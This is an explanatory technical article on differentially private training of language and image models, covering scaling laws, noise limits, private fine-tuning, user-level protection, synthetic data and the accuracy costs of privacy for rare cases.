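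To plan a private run, a developer fixes the number of people, ε and the amount of computation. A program lists the combinations of model size, batch size and number of updates that use exactly that much computation. For each combination, the privacy accountant calculates the necessary noise-batch ratio, and the fitted law predicts the loss. The developer picks the combination with the lowest predicted loss.

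### What more data and computation buy

The loss in these experiments is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct hidden word, averaged over many words. A loss of 2.26 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, because e^2.26 is about 10. The table gives the lowest loss that McKenna and colleagues estimate for each number of people, with enough computation that more would barely help.

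| People | Loss at ε = 1 | Equally likely words at ε = 1 | Loss at ε = 4 | Loss at ε = 64 | FLOPs at which gains stop, ε = 1 | Best model size, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7.28 | 1,450 | 6.65 | 4.63 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 4.6 million |
| 1 million | 5.89 | 360 | 4.62 | 2.82 | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million |
| 10 million | 3.73 | 42 | 2.81 | 1.66 | 3.8 × 10¹⁹ | 17 million |
| 100 million | 2.26 | 10 | 1.66 | 1.23 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 130 million |
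| 1 billion | 1.36 | 4 | 1.23 | 1.20 | 8.5 × 10²² | 330 million |

At ε = 1, the model learns very little from 100,000 people's data, but with a billion people's data it narrows the hidden word down to the equivalent of four options.

Data from ten times as many people also lowers the loss about as much as a 16 times larger ε. Ten million people at ε = 4 give a loss of 2.81, and one million at ε = 64 give 2.82. The same match appears further down the table. This agrees with the approximation of Sander and colleagues, in which raising ε from 4 to 64 makes η about 11 times as large and so reduces the noise about as much as 11 times the records would.

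More computation keeps lowering the loss of unprotected models even at extreme scales, but it stops helping private models beyond a certain point. For 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues put that point at around 10²⁰ FLOPs in their discussion, with a model of 114 million parameters, but at 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs in their detailed results. The figures may differ because the loss flattens so gradually that the point depends on the cut-off used. Both are below the 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs that Google used to train Gemma 3 1B, a small model by current standards.

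The best private models are also much smaller. With 10²² FLOPs, the best size is around 10⁸ parameters, compared with around 10¹⁰ without privacy. Private training depends on large batches, and a smaller model needs less computation per sequence, so it can process many more sequences with the same compute budget. For ε between 1 and 10, the researchers recommend between 1,000 and 100,000 training tokens per parameter. VaultGemma used about 53,000, whereas the usual rule for models trained without privacy is 20.

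Differential privacy pushes developers toward small models, which many products need anyway. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of training computation, but developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Google trained Gemma 3 1B on about 2,000 tokens per parameter and Gemma 3 270M on about 22,000, both without differential privacy. Developers who want a model with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters give up more than those who want a small one.

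Even with a privacy guarantee as weak as ε = 1000, the best number of tokens per parameter followed a pattern closer to the one at ε = 1 than to the one for training without noise.

A developer who copies the settings used for training without differential privacy wastes most of the computation. McKenna and colleagues compared several fixed training plans that each used 10¹⁹ FLOPs and data from ten million people. Training BERT-Large with batches of 1,295 sequences, which is close to what an ordinary scaling law recommends, gave very poor results for most values of ε. The best plan for private training matched the strongest of the fixed plans with a fifth of the computation.

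The benefit of increasing data, computation or ε also depends on the other two. With a fixed number of updates, repeatedly doubling only the batch size, ε or the number of people reduces the noise-batch ratio by less each time. Doubling the batch size together with either of the others keeps reducing the ratio steadily. If the batch size is fixed, even doubling both ε and the number of people eventually has almost no effect.

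McKenna and colleagues suggest that a billion-parameter private model would take, for example, data from one billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ FLOPs. They note that without privacy, a scaling law would recommend about 20 billion parameters and two billion examples.

### How far the predictions reach

The billion-parameter example lies outside the experiments, whose largest model had 778 million parameters. It also fits poorly with the researchers' detailed estimates, in which the best model for a billion people at ε = 16 has 330 million parameters. The best size is the same in all eight settings with a loss below 1.7, so the experiments may have been unable to show the benefit of larger models. The very small differences in the last row of the table may therefore reflect the limits of the experiments as much as the effect of privacy.

 

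The assumption about batch size is also only roughly true. When McKenna and colleagues trained their smallest model at a fixed noise-batch ratio of about 1 in 33,000, it reached a loss of 3.59 with batches of 128, 3.97 with 512 and 4.06 with 8,192. Smaller batches did better, contrary to the researchers' expectations, and they could not explain why. Most of the difference was between batches of 128 and 512, so runs with 1,024 may still represent larger batches fairly well. But the plans in the table use batches of up to 880,000 at ε = 1, far larger than any they tested.

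The predictions are also less reliable for repeated text, because the experimental runs went through their text less than once. The plan for 100 million people at ε = 1 draws each person about 128 times, so the predictions fit best if each person can supply new text for every draw. With only one short text per person, the model would train on the same text repeatedly, and the real loss could be higher than predicted.

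VaultGemma was a test at larger scale. Google first refined the method, estimating the best learning rate from seven runs for each combination of model size and noise, and using separate runs of five different lengths instead of readings from one long run. According to *VaultGemma*, the refined law predicted the final loss to within 1%. This is good evidence that developers can plan a private run of this size. However, it is a single run, and predicting the private model's loss accurately doesn't show how much better the same model would have been without differential privacy.

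### Evidence from images

Sander and colleagues tested the effect of dataset size on CIFAR-10 by varying the number of training images while holding the batch size, noise multiplier and number of updates fixed. The network reached 59.9% accuracy at ε = 150 with 5,000 images, and 74.0% at ε = 7.1 with 50,000. On ImageNet, doubling the training set to 1.2 million images roughly halved ε, to 8, and raised accuracy by 1.3 points.

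More data thus improved both accuracy and privacy. Every update had the same amount of noise in the small and large CIFAR-10 runs, so accuracy rose because the images were more varied. That variety would also help an unprotected network, so the gain doesn't show that the accuracy gap between private and unprotected training shrank. Privacy improved because ε fell, and a developer could instead trade that reduction for less noise.

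The ImageNet experiments also show that more computation doesn't always improve accuracy. At ε = 8, the network reached 36.1% with batches of 16,384 and 72,000 updates. It reached 39.2%, the figure that Cyffers cites, with batches twice as large and a quarter as many updates, which took half the computation. Larger batches were therefore a better use of the privacy budget than more updates. Private training still required a lot of computation. Reproducing the earlier record of De and colleagues took four days on 32 graphics processors, which can train a good network without privacy protection in a few hours.

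### A lower limit on the noise multiplier

The privacy wall is a pattern in the output of privacy accountants. *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a related limit. It considers an attacker who sees every noisy update in one pass through the data and can subtract every other record's contribution. If the target record was in the dataset, it contributed to exactly one of the pass's M updates. The attacker looks for that contribution by checking the largest value left over.

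Among M values of pure noise, the largest is typically about √(2 ln M) standard deviations above zero. The record can add a signal of 1/σ standard deviations. If 1/σ is greater than √(2 ln M), the signal tends to stand out above even the largest noise value. Preventing this requires

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M).

For M = 100,000, ln M is about 11.5, so the noise multiplier must be at least 0.21. With less noise, the attacker can detect a record at least half the time when it is present, while wrongly reporting it at most 8% of the time when it is absent. VaultGemma's 100,000 updates covered about four passes over its training data, so its M is closer to 25,000 and the minimum is 0.22. Google used 0.61, nearly three times that minimum.

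Exceeding the limit doesn't guarantee strong privacy. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, a noise multiplier exactly at the limit gives an ε of at least 19.5 after one pass and at least 219 after 25 passes. A developer who wants an ε of 2 needs much more noise than the theorem requires.

The limit also falls very slowly as M grows, from 0.24 at 5,000 updates per pass to 0.17 at 23 million. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that enlarging the dataset is not enough to avoid the problem. That is true of the noise multiplier, but a model's progress depends on the noise-batch ratio, which the developer can reduce by enlarging the batch. Doubling VaultGemma's batch size would halve the number of updates per pass and raise the limit by only about 4%, while the smallest permitted noise on the average gradient would fall by almost half. The theorem therefore rules out private training with small batches,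 which needs less computation, but it does not cap accuracy for a developer with enough data and computation.

The researchers' experiments support this reading. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes, with the noise multiplier exactly at the limit, and compared it with one trained without clipping or noise.

| Batch size | Noise multiplier | Updates in 25 passes | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with noise | Gap in points |
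|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.29 | 9,750 | 82.2% | 43.4% | 38.8 |
| 512 | 0.33 | 2,425 | 79.5% | 61.9% | 17.6 |
| 4,096 | 0.45 | 300 | 54.5% | 48.3% | 6.2 |

The gap between the private and unprotected networks shrinks from 39 points to 6 as the batch grows, even though the noise multiplier rises. But both networks do poorly with batches of 4,096, because 25 passes then contain only 300 updates. Comparing them at the same batch size understates the loss from privacy, since a developer without privacy constraints would choose the smaller batch. The best private result is 20 points below the best unprotected result of 82.2%.

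More updates make up much of this difference. Sander and colleagues reached 74.0% on CIFAR-10 in a run that also used batches of 4,096. Its noise multiplier was 3, almost seven times the multiplier in the last row of the table, and it made 2,500 updates, or about 205 passes through the data. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison is rough, but the high multiplier clearly didn't prevent learning.

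Larger batches helped less in a test on news articles. Differential privacy lowered the accuracy of a language model with 136 million parameters from 91.4% to 82.6% with batches of 128, and from 90.2% to 82.7% with batches of 512. Ertan and van Dijk chose most of their training settings for runs without noise and reused them with noise, so better tuning might have reduced these losses.

### When the gap narrows and when it widens

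The gap narrows when the number of records and the computation grow together. McKenna and colleagues' estimates give a rough measure of this, although they lack a matching unprotected model for each dataset. Noise does much less damage at ε = 64 than at ε = 1, so the difference in loss between the two can partly substitute for the missing comparison. That difference is 3.07 with one million people, 1.03 with 100 million and 0.16 with one billion. The last value is probably too small, because the experiments could not show how much a larger model would gain at ε = 64.

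The gap widens when the dataset and ε stay fixed while computation gets cheaper. An organization with records from 100 million people and an ε of 1 would reach its lowest loss at 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs or fewer. A competitor with the same records and no privacy requirement could keep improving by training a larger model every year. The private model's lag, measured in years, would therefore grow unless someone found a better training method. One such improvement, by Sander and colleagues, raised private ImageNet accuracy from 32.4% to 39.2% with the same data and ε.

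How many records a developer can add depends on the privacy unit. If each text sequence counts as a record, the number grows with the amount of text, and VaultGemma already had nearly 13 billion. If each person counts as one record, the limit is the world's population of roughly eight billion, and a national health service or a single company has far fewer. The capability loss is therefore harder to reduce through scale under the stronger and more natural guarantee, which covers everything from one person.

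## How much is lost when only the sensitive data is protected?

Most developers who use DP with language models apply it only during fine-tuning on sensitive records, and leave the public pre-training data unprotected. A company could start from an open model that writes fluent English and fine-tune it with DP on its customers' messages. This typically lowers accuracy on standard tests by a few points, whereas using DP throughout training has often lowered it by ten or more.

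### Why fine-tuning tolerates more noise

A model trained from scratch with DP has to learn grammar, word meanings and general knowledge from noisy gradients. Noise does less damage to a pre-trained model, which has already learned these and needs only a comparatively small adjustment, mostly along a few directions in parameter space.

In *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021), Li, Tramèr and colleagues measured how much pre-training helps a model that is then trained with differential privacy. They trained the 125-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on about 40,000 examples to turn tables of facts about restaurants into sentences. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale from 0 to 100. At ε = 8, the model scored 63.2 when it started from pre-trained parameters and 24.2 when it started from random ones.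 Fine-tuning without differential privacy reached 69.5.

Li and colleagues also found that private fine-tuning works better when the task resembles pre-training. To classify film reviews as positive or negative, developers usually add an output layer with random parameters. The researchers instead had RoBERTa-Base fill in a missing word after each review, as it had learned to do in pre-training, and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible". At ε = 8 this raised its accuracy from 85.9% to 92.1%.

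Another way to limit the damage is to train fewer parameters. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021) froze the pre-trained model and trained only small additions to it. One such method, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow tables to each large table of parameters. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table, two tables of 1,000 by 4 contain 8,000 trainable numbers instead of a million. The total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of trained parameters, so training only 0.94% of the parameters, as Yu and colleagues did in one experiment, cuts it to about a tenth. The noise also can't damage the frozen parameters.

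The number of parameters trained with noise can't have been the main obstacle. When Li and colleagues trained all of GPT-2's parameters on the restaurant task, the model did almost as well as with LoRA (63.2 against 63.4), which trained only about 0.1% as many. LoRA still saves memory and computation.

### The first results, and whether larger models lose less

Yu and colleagues compared models of different sizes with and without differential privacy. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In DART, it describes table entries in words.

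| Model | Test | ε | Without DP | With DP | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | MNLI, accuracy | 6.7 | 87.6 | 83.5 | 4.1 |
| RoBERTa-Large | MNLI, accuracy | 6.7 | 90.2 | 87.8 | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 Medium | DART, BLEU | 6.8 | 47.1 | 42.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 Large | DART, BLEU | 6.8 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 4.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | DART, BLEU | 6.8 | 48.1 | 43.8 | 4.3 |

Whether larger models lose less depends on the unprotected scores used for comparison. The researchers found that they did, which was a surprise because more parameters usually mean more noise. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* (2022) lists unprotected results next to private MNLI scores that match those of Li and colleagues at ε = 8. In that comparison the larger model lost slightly more, with RoBERTa-Large falling from 90.3% to 87.0% and RoBERTa-Base from 85.9% to 83.2%.

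The baseline matters even more on QQP, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing. Yu and colleagues report that private training lowers RoBERTa-Large's score from 92.2% to 87.4%, a loss of 4.8 points. *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models* reports a drop from 87.9% to 86.9%, a loss of one point. The private models' scores are only half a point apart, so nearly all the difference between the two losses comes from the unprotected models' scores.

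A model's pre-training data can matter as much as its size. Li and colleagues fine-tuned several models for casual conversation and measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. At ε = 8, GPT-2 Medium's perplexity was 25% higher than without DP (19.3 against 15.4). For DialoGPT-medium, a version of the same model with further pre-training on online conversations, it was only 18% higher (16.8 against 14.3). Human raters gave DialoGPT-medium's replies an average of 3.09 with DP and 3.26 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

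Image models showed the same small losses. De and colleagues pre-trained a network on billions of other images and fine-tuned it privately on ImageNet. It reached 86.7% accuracy at ε = 8, against 88.5% without DP. Under stricter privacy budgets, accuracy fell to 84.4% at ε = 1, a loss of about four points, and to 77.6% at ε = 0.1.

On Places-365, a dataset of scene photographs, De and colleagues found that training every layer with DP at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, from 57.0% to 55.1%. When they trained only the last layer, the loss shrank to 0.1 points, from 54.5% to 54.4%. The smaller loss only reflects a weaker unprotected model, since the private model was also 0.7 points less accurate than when every layer was trained.

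De and colleagues consistently got higher accuracy under differential privacy when they started from stronger pre-trained networks. This finding is safer than the claim that larger models lose less accuracy, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with models trained without privacy protection.

### Does the pattern hold for newer models?

Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) compares ordinary and private fine-tuning of Gemma 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model. Both used 14,732 training examples to teach the model to summarize chat conversations. The main score, ROUGE-1, measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. The model scored 0.341 before fine-tuning, 0.512 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.487 after private fine-tuning at ε = 4. Private fine-tuning therefore kept about 85% of the improvement.

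This comparison probably understates the loss a little. Both runs used the same settings, including batches of 1,024 conversations. Batches that large suit DP-SGD but allow only 43 updates in three passes through the data. A developer who didn't need DP would normally use smaller batches and more updates, and might get a better score. Some of the improvement is only in formatting, because the untuned model added a stray end-of-turn marker to its summaries.

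Other recent work describes larger losses. Dong (2026), in *DP-SelFT*, calls the gap between private and ordinary fine-tuning substantial and says the problem is especially severe for large models. Yu and colleagues found the opposite. *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) says that adding noise across all parameters makes training worse and less stable. Both papers propose new methods, so their authors have a reason to stress the weaknesses of the old ones.

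In *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a second program adjusts the clipping limits and the noise while the model trains. Models trained this way matched the final results of earlier methods with 13% to 43% as many updates, at the same ε, so part of the loss in older studies came from poor training methods rather than from DP itself.

*When FinTech Meets Privacy* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 2 and ChatGLM2, two open models from 2023, on financial text. The models tuned with DP clearly beat their untuned versions, even with a small ε. That comparison is the relevant one for a bank that can't use its records without DP, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy DP takes away. A larger ε didn't always improve accuracy, so small differences between single runs may be due to the settings or to chance.

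The loss looks modest for a current small model on a simple task, but the evidence is mixed on whether it shrinks as models get larger. Gemma 3 4B is far smaller than today's leading models, so its result is weak evidence of how much they would lose.

### The cost of protecting a whole person

In all of these results, the privacy guarantee covers a single example, such as one review, conversation or image. Ganesh and Charles (2025) note in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* that most work on DP also protects single examples. This leaves people who contribute many examples with much weaker protection.

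A privacy guarantee for each email can protect some senders much less than others. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used 240,173 emails from the Enron Corporation, a common dataset for this research. Half of the senders had written no more than two emails, but one had written 5,049, and a guarantee for each email gives that sender almost no protection.

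Chua and colleagues tested two ways to protect everything from one person equally:

- Group privacy keeps at most k records from each person and then runs ordinary DP-SGD with enough noise to hide k records at once.
- User-wise DP-SGD draws a batch of people instead of records. It averages the gradients of several records from each person, clips that average and then adds the noise.

The table gives the perplexity of the smallest GPT-2 after fine-tuning with user-wise DP-SGD on the emails and on BookSum, a collection of book summaries in which each book counted as one "person". Lower perplexity is better.

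| ε | Enron emails | Book summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.1 | 27.4 |
| 1 | 33.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 27.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 27.0 |
| No DP | 18.6 | 24.1 |

On the emails, perplexity at ε = 8 is 52% higher than without DP. Li and colleagues found a much smaller loss, 18% to 27%, for conversations at the same ε when they protected single examples. The data and methods also differ, so the change of privacy unit explains only part of the difference.

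The emails come from about 18,200 senders, so protecting senders instead of emails leaves about one-thirteenth as many units. Under Sander and colleagues' approximation, the noise-batch ratio must then be about 13 times as high to keep the same ε and number of updates. The actual penalty should be smaller, because averaging several emails from one sender gives a steadier gradient.

The book summaries cover only about 184 books. Raising ε from 1 to 8 barely helped, presumably because the model can learn little from so few units at either budget. A hospital with records from a few hundred patients would face the same problem, however many pages each record contains.

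Group privacy did almost as well, with a perplexity of 28.5 on the emails at ε = 8, but it requires more noise for every additional record per person. At ε = 1 it worked better with five emails per sender than with ten, although ten was better without DP. Choosing each sender's longest emails also helped.

An algorithm that should in theory outperform both methods was unlikely to help with the data that Chua and colleagues studied. It adds less noise when the gradients of different users are close together, and it achieves the best possible error if everyone's data comes from the same distribution. The researchers calculated that it would usually help only if the distance between users' gradients were less than a tenth of the clipping limit. In their data the distance was about equal to the limit, because people write about different things.

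In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) compared similar methods on a 350-million-parameter model, using news articles and posts from the programming site Stack Overflow. They calculated exactly how much noise it takes to hide k records, which is less than the simple rule of multiplying ε by k would require. Even with this improvement, sampling records worked significantly worse than sampling people when the privacy requirement was strict or a lot of compute was available, though it did better in some other settings.

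### Private synthetic data

An organization can use DP once to create artificial records and train its other models on those, instead of training every model with DP. DP's privacy guarantee carries over to the artificial records, so the organization can reuse or share them without using more of the privacy budget. Without DP, the records would not be safe, because the model that generates them could copy real ones.

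The first route is to fine-tune a generator:

1. Choose the privacy unit and limit how many records each person contributes.
2. Fine-tune a public language model on the private records with DP-SGD.
3. Have the fine-tuned model write as many new records as needed.
4. Train other models on these records in the ordinary way.

The second route leaves the public model unchanged and uses the private records only to guide it. In a method called Private Evolution, the organization takes these steps:

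1. Have the public model write a varied set of candidate records.
2. For each private record, find the most similar candidate and give it one vote.
3. Add random noise to the vote totals.
4. Keep the candidates with the most votes and have the model write variations of them.
5. Repeat from the second step with the new candidates.

A person with one record changes one total by one vote in each round, and the noise hides that change. If a candidate has 400 votes, noise of around 10 hardly affects its rank, but with only a few votes per candidate the selection would be close to random. The method therefore also works better with more people. Its results can't be better than what the public model can write, which limits the method for specialized records.

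DP inference, another form of private querying, generates the artificial text one token at a time. The organization puts different private records into many copies of a prompt, combines the model's predictions for the next token, and picks a token so that no single record can influence the choice much. Each token uses some of the privacy budget, so this method suits smaller amounts of text.

*How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025) concludes that DP fine-tuning produces the best artificial text when there is enough private data and computation. Private querying is mainly useful when an organization lacks these or can't change the model's parameters.

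The losses on later tasks can be small. *Preserving Privacy in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which Yue and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Yelp reviews, used them to generate new reviews, and trained classifiers on the generated text. With GPT-2 Large, DP reportedly lowered the classifiers' accuracy by 0.008%. That would be less than one review in 10,000, so the figure may be a fraction misreported as a percentage. If so, the loss would be 0.8 percentage points, which is still small.

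Both sides of this comparison use artificial reviews, so it isolates the effect of DP. A company that could train on the real reviews would also have to count whatever accuracy it loses by switching to artificial ones. DP made a clear difference to privacy, since the generator without it reproduced planted test phrases 80% of the time.

Classification accuracy can also be high when the generated text is badly written. In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Model Initialization and Self-Distillation*, Ngong, Near and Mireshghallah (2025) found grammar errors, spelling mistakes and missing punctuation in text from models trained with DP-SGD. They then trained a model on filtered artificial text from a small public model, fine-tuned it with DP, and trained it again on its own outputs, which reduced these errors by 84%. Misspelled reviews may be good enough to train a classifier, but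 training a chatbot requires better text.

### Do the tests resemble sensitive data?

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that results like these may make private fine-tuning look better than it is, because the "private" data in the tests closely resembles the public data. All ten categories in CIFAR-10, such as cats and airplanes, also appear in ImageNet. De and colleagues' network, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with DP, reached 94.7% accuracy at ε = 1, against 56.8% when trained from scratch, but it had already learned to recognize these kinds of objects during pre-training.

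Some models don't need the private data. OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images and captions on the web, reaches 96.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without fine-tuning. Its privacy budget for CIFAR-10 is therefore zero, and the small gap between it and the best models is little evidence of how well DP-SGD works.

Sensitive data may be much less like the web. BASIC-L, another model trained on web images, reached 85.7% accuracy on ImageNet's thousand categories without fine-tuning. On PCam, a medical dataset with two categories, it reached 59.6%, not far above guessing. Tramèr and colleagues say researchers don't know whether most sensitive tasks resemble public data ("Transfermania") or not ("Privacyland"), and call for tests on medical records, emails and similar material.

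Tramèr and colleagues point to image models that were fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays and came close to the best unprotected results. They count this as evidence for Transfermania, but add that the work covers only a few datasets and doesn't show how well DP would have done without pre-training.

Yu, Gopi and colleagues (2024) chose the Enron emails for *Selective Pre-training for Private Fine-tuning* because suitable public pre-training data for such text is hard to find. After private fine-tuning on the emails at ε = 7.3, models with at most 355 million parameters predicted them better than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, did without fine-tuning. The smaller models therefore learned something from the private data that a larger model hadn't learned from the web.

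They also trained a classifier with DP to recognize public text that resembles the emails, then pre-trained models only on the closest matches. With this selection, a model with 82 million parameters matched one with 124 million. The selection helped private fine-tuning more than ordinary fine-tuning, which supports the view that the loss from DP depends on how closely the public data fits the task.

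*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* tested whether private fine-tuning teaches a model anything new. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-J-6B at ε = 8 and ε = 16 and compared its predictions with those of the original model. The predictions differed more on new Wikipedia articles than on text from pre-training, so the model had learned from the new articles. However, a model can learn from articles and still get facts wrong.

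These replies show that private fine-tuning can do more than reuse what a model already knows. Its losses can still be large, as Chua and colleagues found on the Enron emails when they protected each sender.

### Is public data really public?

The other main objection is that the model can still leak private data that was left unprotected. Tramèr and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages with a very strict ε of 0.1 and advertises the result as private. The model might still reveal the phone number and address of the man whose details Carlini and colleagues extracted from GPT-2, even though the company had protected all the data it meant to protect.

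People also don't always choose to make their data public. GPT-2's training text included a log of a political chat whose participants probably didn't know anyone had recorded it. Tramèr and colleagues worry that calling models trained on such data private will make people distrust DP even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

One reply, from Yu and colleagues in 2021, is that the pre-trained models are already public, so any harm to privacy has already happened. This is reasonable for a researcher testing a method on GPT-2, but weaker for a company that puts the model into a new product, where many more people may come across the information. It also doesn't apply to models that no one has trained yet.

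Li and colleagues accept the concern and recommend building more carefully selected public datasets. Developers could use sources unlikely to contain personal information, or text whose authors have agreed to its use. Tramèr and colleagues also support this. It is unclear whether such datasets would be large and varied enough to keep the losses from private fine-tuning small.

Tramèr and colleagues also point out that the best results came from models too large to run on a phone, so users would have to send their data to a company's servers. Smaller models have improved since then, and Yu, Gopi and colleagues designed their email models to be small and fast. Choosing a smaller model may still reduce accuracy, and the usual comparison of the same model with and without DP doesn't measure that loss.

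Pre-training with DP, as Google did with VaultGemma, would also protect the people in the public data, but the model would lose much more capability.

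## What do privately trained models fail to learn?

Models trained with differential privacy (DP) lose the most accuracy on whatever is rare in their training data, and an average score can hide this. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a network to read handwritten digits after cutting the number of images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. Trained without DP, the network read 97% of the 8s and 99% of the 2s correctly. Trained with DP at ε = 6.2, it read 98% of the 2s correctly but only 77% of the 8s. If the other digits each lost one point, as the 2s did, average accuracy fell by only about three points.

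Clipping and noise did this damage together; with either one alone, the network still classified 93% of the 8s correctly. A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, and because the network was bad at them, their gradients had lengths above 100, compared with 11 to 23 for the common digits. Clipping cut all of these to a length of 1, so the 8s lost the extra weight that would have made up for their small number, and the noise obscured much of what was left.

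### Why rare cases need memorization

A mathematical argument by Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, implies that some of this loss is unavoidable. Feldman treats data as a mixture of many small subpopulations, such as photographs of one bird species from one angle. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, a pattern known as a long tail. The argument runs as follows:

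1. In a dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once.
2. Some of these make up about 1/n of all data, so similar cases will come up again when people use the model. Others are so rare that they almost never will.
3. A single example looks the same either way, so the learner can't tell which kind it has.
4. Memorizing the answer helps with the first kind and costs almost nothing with the second, so the most accurate learner memorizes both.

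Feldman also calculated how much a learner's error rate rises if it doesn't memorize. If 50,000 examples come from 50,000 subpopulations, and the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on, about 17% of the examples will be the only one from their subpopulation. Each of these that the learner gets wrong adds at least 0.47/n to its error rate, where n is the number of examples. A learner that guesses among ten possible answers gets nine in ten of these examples wrong, which raises its error rate by at least 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, above a minimum of about 15%.

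DP limits this kind of memorization directly. Suppose only one training record mentions the town where a person was born, and 10,000 towns are equally likely. A model trained without the record names the right town one time in 10,000. Leaving δ aside, training on the record can raise this chance to at most 0.07% at ε = 2 and 30% at ε = 8. Each further record multiplies the limit by the same factor, so a model trained at ε = 2 needs at least five records about the town before it can name the right one every time, and actual training may need far more.

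The argument applies only when the rest of the data gives no clue to the rare case. It is unclear how far such results extend to typical datasets, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025).

### New facts and invented ones

Language models that haven't learned a fact often make one up, which researchers call hallucination. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues measured how differential privacy affects hallucination. They chose GPT-J-6B because its public training data contains nothing written after 2020, which let them find Wikipedia articles it was not trained on. They mixed 124 such articles on AI and 231 on science with 20,000 others, then fine-tuned the model on all of them. They mostly describe the privacy unit as a sequence of 512 tokens.

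The researchers then gave the model each title and had it write the article. A second language model split each generated article into individual claims and checked them against the real article. The table shows the average share of claims that the real article supported.

| GPT-J-6B | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7% | 56.1% |
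| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

Ordinary fine-tuning raised the score by 4.8 points, to 37.7%. Private fine-tuning at ε = 16 kept about a fifth of that gain, reaching 33.8%, and at ε = 8 it kept none. On science articles, it kept a little over a third of the gain at either privacy budget. But Gemma 3 4B kept about 85% of its improvement when it was privately trained to summarize conversations, a task that requires no new facts.

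These shares are rough. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-J-6B without DP on older Wikipedia articles only, and this version scored 30.3% on AI topics. Measured from that baseline, the private model at ε = 16 kept nearly half of the gain. The difference between the private and ordinary models on AI topics was also not statistically significant when the researchers compared topics instead of single responses.

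Private fine-tuning did not damage what the model already knew. On 250 articles from GPT-J-6B's original training data, the private versions scored 29.5% and 30.6%, and the ordinary one scored 30.4%.

Five computer science graduate students checked claims from 30 of the AI articles. On 15 of these, both the ordinary model and the private one (ε = 16) had scored at least 50% in the automatic check. For those 15, the students gave the ordinary model's claims an average correctness score of 0.51 out of 1 and the private model's 0.43. They found support in the real article for 54% of the ordinary model's claims and 32% of the private model's. On the other 15 articles, the two models scored about equally poorly on correctness, but the students found support for 19% of the ordinary model's claims and 9% of the private model's. The automatic score may therefore understate the loss from private training,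 although the students and the checking model often disagreed about which claims had support.

The private models also repeated the same errors across responses. When asked for an article on AlphaEvolve, an AI system, the ordinary model wrongly described it as a tool for generating molecular structures. Both private models described it as a video game and invented a studio or types of enemies for it.

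Ramesh and colleagues link such errors to flatter word probabilities. They counted how many of the likeliest next tokens were needed to cover 90% of the probability, and the private models needed more, especially at the stricter budget. Flattening does little harm as long as the right word remains the most likely. On older articles, the private model at ε = 16 and the ordinary model shared 71% of these likely tokens, and their factual scores were about equal. On new articles they shared 62%, and the private model made more errors. This is a correlation, so flattening may not be what causes the errors.

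Perplexity, a common measure in studies of private fine-tuning, does not always reflect a loss of accuracy. The private models' articles often had lower perplexity than the ordinary model's but were less accurate.

Better training can remove some errors. *Decreasing Inconsistencies in Differentially Private Language Models through Self-Distillation* reduced hallucinations by 91% on average by combining DP-SGD with distillation. Training a model on its own outputs may reduce contradictions, but it can't add facts the model never learned.

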